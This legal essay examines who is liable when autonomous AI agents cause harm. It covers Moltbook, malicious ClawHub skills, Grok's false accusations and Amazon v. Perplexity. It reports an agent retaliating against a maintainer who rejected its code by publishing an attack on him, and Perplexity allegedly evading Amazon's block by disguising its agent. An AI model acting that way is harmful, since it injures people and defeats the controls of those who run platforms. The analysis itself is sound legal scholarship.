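# Who is legally responsible for harm done on platforms used by autonomous AI agents

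## Platforms used by AI agents, and the people a victim could sue

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other computer systems without a person approving each step. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a basic chatbot only answers questions about flights. People now use agents to post on social networks, fetch software from public registries and shop. Some of these agents cause harm by spreading falsehoods about real people, passing on harmful code, or spending money in shops that forbid agents. Neither US nor EU law treats software as a person, so a victim cannot sue the agent itself and has to sue the person who set it to work, the firms that made it, or the firm that runs the platform where it acted. As of 6 December 2026, courts in the United States and Europe have settled only scattered parts of the question of who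 must pay.

### Where agents and platforms meet

Moltbook is a discussion site laid out like Reddit where only AI agents may post and people may only read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program first written by the developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, where it can manage files directly and connect to messaging apps such as Signal (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

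To register an agent on Moltbook, the owner sends it one line telling it to read a file on the site and follow the instructions, according to an early version of the home page captured by the software developer Simon Willison. The agent signs itself up and sends back a link, and the owner posts a tweet to prove ownership. The owner doesn't have to do anything after that. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the file has the agent add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that sets off a checklist of recurring tasks. From 5 February, the agent fetched a fresh instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook therefore sets some of the agent's tasks, even though the agent runs on the owner's machine.

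Nobody knows exactly how many agents use Moltbook. The site claimed more than 1.6 million by 5 February. The security firm Wiz, which got into the site's database through a configuration error, put the number of human owners at about 17,000, or about 88 agents each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, nothing limited how fast one person could register agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had his own agent register a million. Far fewer accounts post. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 that did in the forty days to 9 March, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a larger collection.

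Some of those accounts are hardly agents, since a person could post under an agent's name with a simple web request. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous posting from human-influenced posting by its timing. An agent on a timer posts at fairly even intervals, and a person prompting it makes them less regular. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li was able to check the method when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and every owner had to log in again. The irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. The method is still rough, because an owner can dictate posts on a schedule and some agents post unevenly for technical reasons. But a court would care about the difference it tries to measure,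 because a person who dictates a lie through an agent is in a different position from a person whose agent made one up on its own.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta also hired Schlicht and the co-founder Ben Parr, and that it did not disclose the price. Schlicht had said he wrote none of the site's code himself. The change of owner could matter to a victim looking for someone able to pay damages.

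Most posters on the social network X are people, and X itself runs the best-known agent there, Grok. X describes Grok as an AI assistant that enhances X's own functions and runs on a model from xAI, a company in the same group. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* describes how users can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply. A platform-run agent is one that the platform operator runs on its own service, like Grok, and an outside agent is one that someone else deploys, like nearly every agent on Moltbook. Replies by @grok have already led to court cases.

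Agents also use platforms to get add-ons. ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw. A skill is mostly plain-language instructions that direct the agent to run commands, use the network, or open files and passwords. *After the Party*, a study of the registry, found that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined the 66,157 skills publicly available on 20 April and confirmed that 627 of them, just under 1%, were malicious. A handful of publishers were behind most of the malicious skills.

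AI agents also use online shops. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, contains an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it buys things on Amazon. When a customer asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving through the site. Amazon receives traffic only from the customer's browser, never from Perplexity's servers.

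### What agents post on Moltbook

Two studies have estimated how much of Moltbook's content is harmful. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to label 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts from the site's first seventeen days. It classed 18.28% as harmful: 12.88% manipulative, 3.7% toxic and 1.48% malicious (such as scams, password theft and destructive commands). Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts labelled by two human experts, then used a program to give each of 2.49 million posts and comments the label whose examples it most resembled. They classed 27.6% as harmful: 17.3% manipulative, 3.1% toxic and 7.2% malicious.

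Both studies find that manipulation makes up most of the total, but it is also the least reliable category. When 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts by hand, most disagreements with the model concerned manipulation, and the firm warns that its classifier may apply that label too often. On malicious content the studies differ almost fivefold. Part of the gap may come from the material, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and covered a longer period, and part from the method, since a post warning about a scam can resemble a scam. The lower figure looks more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the posts behind it, though that review could not find malicious posts the model had missed. Neither study counted false statements about real people, and much manipulative or insulting text is lawful, so the figures indicate how much trouble an operator has to deal with but not how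 many people could sue.

### The possible defendants

The deployer is the person or firm that sets a particular agent to work. The EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly, excluding people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers choose the agent's goal and which accounts and files it may use, and they can switch it off. On Moltbook they also write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, which is why 10a Labs describes the agents as closer to directed personas than to independent actors. Deployers control what an agent is for, but have much less control over what it writes in reply to another agent.

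Besides the deployer, there are two kinds of developer, and sometimes one firm is both. The agent developer makes the software around the model and decides what the agent can do, including whether it can run commands on the computer, whether it can install add-ons from strangers, and whether it must ask before deleting anything. OpenClaw allows the first two. It is also an open-source project with a community of contributors, so a victim may struggle to establish who counts as its developer. The model developer trains the AI model, and so influences how often it invents facts and how easily instructions hidden in a web page can divert it. A model developer can cut off a misbehaving customer if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download.

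The platform operator decides who gets in, what proof of identity they must give, what the feed shows and what comes down. The operator of an agent network may also be able to change its members' plans as often as every half hour by editing the instruction files they follow, which the operator of a human forum cannot do. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after Moltbook changed its instruction files. When the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Daily posts fell 48% after Moltbook rewrote a checklist around 1 March to include a line against posting merely because time had passed. One measure did not work as intended, and the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled after Moltbook introduced a puzzle to verify agents and loosened its rules on following. These are all before-and-after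 comparisons on a site where much else was changing.

A victim may also be able to sue the person who wrote an add-on that an agent installed, or the person who typed the question that a platform-run agent answered. In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user from South Carolina, alleging that he had used it to make sexual abuse material depicting children. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time facing suits that argued instead that the company is responsible for what Grok makes.

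### The kinds of liability

Fault liability makes people pay for harm they caused on purpose or by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Strict liability makes them pay no matter how careful they were, as the maker of a defective product often must. Secondary liability applies to people who helped someone else commit a wrong or enabled it.

Platforms also have defences that can end a case before a court considers these questions. Some are immunities, which block a type of claim outright. The main American one is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Others are conditional exemptions, which protect the defendant only while it meets certain conditions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for its users' illegal content unless it knows about the content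 and fails to act. Both laws were written for services that carry other people's content, and it is often unclear who counts as the provider of content an agent produces.

### Three cases

In Case A, an agent posts a false accusation that a named private person, say a schoolteacher, stole money from her employer. No person wrote the accusation or read it before it appeared. In one version, an outside agent that a member of the public deployed on the network posts it. In the other, a platform-run agent posts it under the platform's own account name in reply to a user's question.

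Defamation law developed around human speakers, and liability commonly depends on what the speaker knew, or should have checked, about the truth of the statement. Here the deployer may never have heard of the teacher. With an outside agent, the platform can reply that the words came from somebody else, who may be identifiable only by an email address. With a platform-run agent, the operator can hardly blame another account holder, but it can blame the user's question or text that a stranger planted to mislead the model. Something similar happened in August 2026, when Grok produced false accusations against Elon Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports Grok's own explanation that planted text had caused the failure, but a chatbot's account of its own malfunction is poor evidence of the cause. Musk is also a public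 figure, who must prove more than a private person to win a defamation case in the United States, so the teacher's claim would raise different questions.

In Case B, an agent shares an add-on on a platform. Other people's agents install it, and it destroys their owners' files. Links from a network to a registry are already common. Of 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected on the network Moltbook, 48.4% led to the registry ClawHub. Attacks also already happen, although the known ones mostly involve theft rather than destruction. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had supplied 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that this was easy because a publisher needed only one file and an account more than a week old, and nobody checked who the publisher was.

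Case B is difficult because so many parties handle the add-on. Its author may be impossible to find. The deployer of the agent that shared it may not have known what it contained. The registry stored it, the network spread the link, and the agent developer built software that installs add-ons without being asked. The victims are deployers too, and they gave their own agents access to the files. It is also hard to say what a careful registry would have caught. *After the Party* (2026) compared three security scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, more than a third. Malicious skills do get removed, and by 15 July only 23 of the 627 in the April snapshot were still identifiable in the registry. But removal does little for an owner who had already lost files in April.

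In Case C, a customer's agent buys goods on a shop's site, although the shop has forbidden agents. Here the complainant is the shop, which operates the platform. The shop allows the customer to use the site, but the agent uses the same browser and account as the customer. The shop could sue the customer, who may never have read the ban, or the agent's developer, who may never have agreed to it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over nearly these facts. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant so that Amazon could recognise and block it. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw it out on 4 August. The court held that the customer,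 not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the federal and Californian anti-hacking statutes. It left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision leaves much of Case C open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling covers only those two statutes, at a preliminary stage, and that Amazon may still have claims in contract or tort. The result could also differ for a more autonomous agent, or one whose developer's servers contact the shop directly. The appeal was also not about a mistaken purchase. Suppose the agent orders twelve coffee machines for a customer who wanted one. The shop has shipped them and the customer refuses to pay, though neither made the mistake.

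## How the law treats an agent's act as the act of a person

A court can give judgment only against a defendant with legal personality, the capacity to own property and owe duties. People have it, and companies have it because legislatures gave it to them. Software does not, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying it to AI. Legislatures could instead grant it to AI. Admiralty courts let a creditor sue a ship, for instance, but that works because the court can sell the ship. An AI agent normally owns nothing, so winning a case against it would not get the schoolteacher in Case A any money.

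Courts therefore look for a person or firm behind the software, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution determines whose act it was, but not whether the act was wrongful.

### The agent as a tool

The simplest approach treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. The American Law Institute, whose restatements summarise US common law for judges, took this view in its 2006 restatement of agency law. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

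In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result for a chatbot in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt to buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. This advice was wrong, as another page on the site showed, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

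The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not make the airline automatically liable for every mistake. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, which is an ordinary finding of negligence. Attribution was easy because one firm ran both the chatbot and the website, much as X runs Grok. Attribution is harder when a customer, a developer and a platform share control of the same tool.

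### Contracts that software makes

Contract law had to deal with automated acts early, because companies were already ordering stock by computer in the 1990s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is now law in every US state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one. Under section 9, an electronic order binds a person if it was that person's act, and according to the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. A similar rule in a federal statute from 2000 also covers New York.

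The drafters thought of the electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. But they wrote in the comments that programs might one day learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left courts free to adapt the definition if that happened. The definition therefore probably covers modern AI agents.

These rules only help people who are making a deal. The teacher in Case A has no contract with the person whose agent accused her.

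### The comparison with an employee

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the teacher could recover from the deployer without proving that the deployer was at fault. Under the tool theory, she would normally have to prove some fault, so the choice of analogy could decide her case.

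The usual objection to applying agency law to software is that agency is a relationship between two persons. *Delegating to Machines*, a slide deck on the law of AI agents, notes that under the American restatement an agent has to be a person with legal capacity. The agent must also agree to act for the principal, and then owes the principal duties such as loyalty, but software can neither agree nor owe duties.

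Software's lack of legal duties matters more than its lack of consent. When an employee injures someone by breaking a duty to that person, the employer is liable for the employee's wrong. If software owes the teacher no duty, it has not wronged her, so the deployer cannot be liable for a wrong by the software.

A supporter of the analogy could reply that courts can make the deployer pay whenever a human assistant who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, without pretending the software is a person. That would stop a firm from escaping liability by replacing a clerk with a program. This policy seems reasonable, but it would be a new form of strict liability, not an application of the old rule. Courts would also have to decide who the employer is, which normally depends on who had the right to control the work. On Moltbook, the deployer, the agent developer and the site each control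 some of it.

California has barred one defence without choosing between the analogies. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person was at fault, so the statute does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be. It plainly covers a platform operator that runs its own agents. An operator that only hosts other people's agents could argue that it never developed, modified or used them, but that would be harder if its site keeps sending them instructions.

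### Amazon's case against Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first federal appeals decision on whom the law treats as acting when an AI agent acts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegations that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet browser on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours. Comet allegedly sent Google Chrome's user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to websites, which made its shopping agent, the Assistant, look like an ordinary customer.

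Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon did not believe in people's right to have an employee acting for them, CX Dive reported. In court, it compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. The browser comparison is safer for Perplexity's customers, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs.

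Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Her injunction barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's systems and, according to HaystackID, ordered the company to destroy the data it had collected there. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that two appeals judges had suspended the injunction by 17 March.

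At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. On 4 August the court chose a different analogy.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and thereby obtained information. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous panel, based the decision solely on the word "accessed".

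In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The panel first considered whether Perplexity's own machines did that. They did not, because only the customer's browser exchanged data with Amazon. The judges said the clearest description of this arrangement was in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, filed with others in support of Perplexity.

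The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The panel read "whoever" to mean a person, so the Assistant itself could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool", Smith wrote. For the meaning of "whoever" he cited a dictionary and a definition that Congress wrote for federal firearms law. Using the firearms definition is odd but probably harmless, since the CFAA's own definition of a person also covers individuals and organisations.

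The panel still had to decide whose tool the Assistant was, and it concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. This is the most debatable step, because the customer and Perplexity both direct the Assistant. The customer asks for a coffee machine, and Perplexity's servers determine how to find one in the shop. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry, but it did not say how much more control would be enough.

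In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman writes that at some point a software provider does enough to become the legally relevant actor, but nobody can currently see where that point is. He compares a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. Ticket brokers used RMG's software to quickly buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG.

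Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that gathered a person's social-media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit held it liable because it kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had consented. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) explains that the case established that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have agreed to it.

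The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than rejecting it. The earlier court had focused on authorisation and, according to Ropes & Gray, assumed access without much analysis. Power's own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The panel found the Assistant more similar, though not identical, to a browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' screens.

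So a good deal depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, the customer might notice no difference, but Perplexity would find it much harder to avoid *Power Ventures*. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises developers not to connect their own systems directly to the sites their agents use. The distinction makes sense in a statute about breaking into computers, but it is a poor guide to who should pay for harm in general, because a developer can have just as much influence over an agent that runs on the customer's laptop.

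The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil CFAA cases because the same words also define the crime. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity were an intruder, customers who let it in might be guilty of helping it, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers someone who "causes" access. The panel said the focus was still on the person accessing or causing the access, and that this was the customer. This part of the opinion is less convincing, because a company whose servers send an agent instructions for navigating a shop arguably helps cause the visit, even if the customer wanted it.

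To meet the remaining requirements for an injunction, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the panel found this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant for it. The evidence of security risks did not persuade the panel either.

### What the court left open, and what followed

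The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and expressly left tort claims open. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. A footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, and the case went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the judges something that its own servers show to be false. If that statement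 was about how Comet connects to Amazon, and Amazon can prove it was false, the August ruling would carry much less weight in this case, because the panel decided only on the record it had.

Amazon also began blocking Meta's assistant Muse that week. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions that customers had agreed to. The notice was aimed at the customer as well as the developer, which fits a ruling that the customer is the one using the site.

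### When nobody gave the instruction

The tool theory works best when the agent does roughly what its user wanted. A Comet customer who asks for a coffee machine from Amazon intends to enter Amazon's site. Suppose someone asks an agent to check whether a machine is in stock, and the agent guesses a password and enters the supplier's private database. If the agent is a tool, its user has arguably "accessed" the database. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and the user never thought of entering the database.

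The developer can make a similar argument. Perplexity argued on appeal that neither building a browser nor automatically responding to users' prompts is intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). If courts accept both arguments, an agent could break into a computer without any person having violated the statute. EFF was right that difficult questions about AI "intent" did not matter in Perplexity's case, but only because the customers wanted the agent to visit the site. Those questions would matter in a case about break-ins like those by AI laboratories' agents in 2026.

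The Morris worm, the obvious precedent for software that behaves in ways its author did not expect, is of limited help with AI agents. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread through the early internet. It copied itself far faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He argued that he had not intended the damage, but in 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA, because the version then in force required only that he intend the unauthorised access. Morris had not chosen each computer, but he had written the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use. Someone who asks an agent about coffee machines has not chosen to have it enter any computer without permission.

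In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability depends on intention, people might avoid it by using a program instead of a person. They want the law to judge AI agents by objective standards, which courts already use elsewhere. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or it can require reasonable care regardless of intention. In practice, the standard would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program, rather than to the program itself, and they would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Ayres and Balkin add that rules about a speaker's state of mind exist partly so that people are not afraid to speak, a concern that does not apply to programs.

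The argument for objective standards is strong for ordinary damages claims, where courts routinely judge conduct objectively. It is much weaker for a statute like the CFAA that also defines a crime. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a criminal jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. A court could presume intent only in civil cases, but the Ninth Circuit has insisted that the CFAA's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Objective standards also don't settle which of several people failed to take care. If all of them were careful, the victim gets nothing, whereas she would be compensated if courts treated the agent like an employee.

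AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm, may not help the plaintiff either. A defendant who says "I never intended to enter that computer" is disputing intent, which the plaintiff must prove, rather than blaming the AI's autonomy. A negligence claim therefore looks more promising than a claim under the anti-hacking statutes when an agent breaks in unprompted.

### Case C: the unwanted customer and the twelve coffee machines

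The shop in Case C can object to the agent using its site at all. If the agent runs in the customer's own browser, as the Assistant does, an anti-hacking claim against its developer will probably fail in the nine western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, though courts elsewhere are free to disagree. If the developer's servers instead log in directly after the shop has told the developer to stop, the shop still has the stronger argument under *Power Ventures*.

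Other claims against the developer have their own obstacles. For trespass to a computer system, California's Supreme Court requires some harm to the system or how it works (*Intel v. Hamidi*, 2003), and one shopping trip causes almost none. For breach of contract, the shop must show that the developer accepted its terms, though such a claim can succeed. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA, but a district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn.

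The customer did accept the shop's terms, so a contract claim against the customer is easier. But the shop would recover little, because it made a sale and lost almost nothing from the visit. Closing the account would be more useful than suing. The Ninth Circuit treats the customer as the one accessing the site, but the customer is still unlikely to have violated the CFAA, because *Power Ventures* held that merely breaking a website's terms is not enough. A customer who got around a block on their own account would be at greater risk.

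In the United States, the order for the twelve coffee machines binds the customer. The agent was the customer's electronic agent and ordered through the customer's account, and section 14 doesn't require a person to have reviewed the purchase. The shop's ban on agents doesn't release the customer, because the shop accepted the order by shipping it.

Section 10 of the same act protects an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave no chance to correct it. The rule fits this case poorly because the customer's own software made the mistake. Even if a court treated the mistake as the customer's, the rule would usually not apply, because most online shops display the quantity before payment and let the buyer change it.

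The customer could still rely on the general law of mistake. If only one side was mistaken, that side can usually cancel only if the other had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, and not if it took the risk of the mistake. A shop might reasonably think that an order for twelve machines is for an office, but it would have reason to know that an order for twelve hundred, sent to a flat, was a mistake.

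When both sides use software, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known or believed when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and held the platform liable for the reversal. The court could rely on the programmer's knowledge because the programs followed fixed rules. If an AI agent buys twelve coffee machines from a shop, no programmer has written a rule for that purchase, so a court would probably have to look at what the customer and the shop's staff knew.

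So the customer has to pay for all twelve unless the shop takes them back, as many shops do. In the EU, national contract law decides whether the order was binding, but a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and usually pays only to return the goods. If the customer is still left with a loss, the only party left to claim against is the agent's developer. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but the customer would still need to show that the developer broke a promise or duty, and software licences often limit how much can be recovered.

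## Terms of service and the problem of finding the deployer

A platform operator can disclaim responsibility for other people's agents in its terms of service, as Moltbook now does. The code-sharing site GitHub and the developer OpenAI do the same. These clauses are useful against the companies' own users, but much less so against the people those users' agents harm.

### What users agree to

Moltbook began with five short rules. According to Shapiro (2026), in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, the rules made agents responsible for the content they posted and instructed owners to monitor and manage their agents. Since nobody can sue an agent, making agents responsible for their posts leaves no one responsible. This rule resembles Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, and a court would probably have given it as little weight.

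Within days of Meta's purchase in March 2026, Moltbook replaced the rules with full terms of service. These deny agents "legal eligibility" and make users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. The clause applies "irrespective of whether such actions or omissions were intended", as quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. So a user can't avoid responsibility to Moltbook by saying that the agent acted on its own.

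Moltbook also made sure that people had accepted the terms. It cancelled every agent's API key, the secret string that lets the agent post. To get a new one, owners had to agree to the new terms and pass a check that they were human, according to an X post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Meta Acquires Moltbook*. This matters because US courts usually enforce online terms only if the user had fair notice of them and did something to accept them. Moltbook could have argued that an agent registering itself had accepted the original rules on its owner's behalf, but it is much easier to show that a person accepted the terms.

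GitHub requires a human to create each account and give a valid email address, and its terms make that person alone responsible for whatever happens when the account is used. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to terms of service, recorded in May that GitHub still prohibited accounts registered by bots. GitHub does let people set up a "machine account" for automated work, but the owner is responsible for that account too. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the indemnity clause, a user whose activity leads to a dispute has to pay for GitHub's legal defence and any damages or settlement, though the user keeps control of how to fight the claim.

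OpenAI changed its terms on 30 September 2026 to cover its autonomous agents, called Dots. According to ConductAtlas, the terms require users to give the agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor them, and make users liable for the agents' transactions. If a Dot ordered the twelve coffee machines in Case C, the customer would owe the shop the money under ordinary contract law anyway. If the customer then asked OpenAI to cover the loss, OpenAI could cite the new terms in its defence.

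### What such a clause is worth in court

The clause does have effects between the operator and the user. The operator can close the account of someone whose agent misbehaves, and an indemnity lets it pass on the cost of a lawsuit. The phrase "solely responsible" is weaker than an indemnity because it doesn't clearly require the user to pay anyone's costs. Even with an indemnity, US courts generally want clear wording before making a user pay for the operator's own negligence.

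The word "solely" could also matter if a victim sues the deployer first. A defendant can often ask others who contributed to the harm to pay a share, but Moltbook could reply that the deployer had agreed to bear full responsibility.

None of this affects the schoolteacher in Case A, because she never agreed to Moltbook's terms. The US Supreme Court wrote in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." She can sue Moltbook as if the clause did not exist, and Moltbook would have to rely on statutory defences. But she probably can't enforce the clause against the deployer, because courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit that outsider, and Moltbook wrote this one to protect itself. At most, she could use the clause as evidence that the deployer knew the agent was their responsibility.

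The owners who lost their files in Case B are in a worse position because their agents also use Moltbook. If an owner's agent follows a link on Moltbook and installs a destructive add-on, the owner has accepted sole responsibility for the installation. Moltbook's clause is therefore strongest against its own users. It doesn't protect the add-on's author, who isn't a party to the contract between Moltbook and the owners.

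Terms of service don't fully protect an operator, even against users who accepted them. California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. An operator also can't pass a regulatory duty to its users. If the DSA requires it to assess certain risks, it has to do so whatever its users have agreed to.

Consumer law may defeat the clause as well. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A hobbyist might have a good argument, since Moltbook's clause covers even unintended acts and Moltbook itself sends the agents instructions. US courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, but unconscionability is usually harder to show. Moltbook also accepts users from the age of 13, and minors in California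 can usually cancel their contracts, so the clause may be unenforceable against a 15-year-old.

Even a valid clause helps only if the deployer can pay and can be identified. A student who runs an agent for fun can't pay a six-figure judgment, whatever the student promised Moltbook. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and someone with little to lose also has less reason to be careful. Collecting from someone nobody can identify is just as hard. DigitalToday reported that people could still join Moltbook with only an X account after the March changes. Identification is rarely a problem in Case C, because the shop has the customer's name, address and payment card.

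### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words on its blog. The attack worked to some extent. Shambaugh writes in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

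At first nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked its owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. He proposed that the owner send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the agent without revealing the owner's identity.

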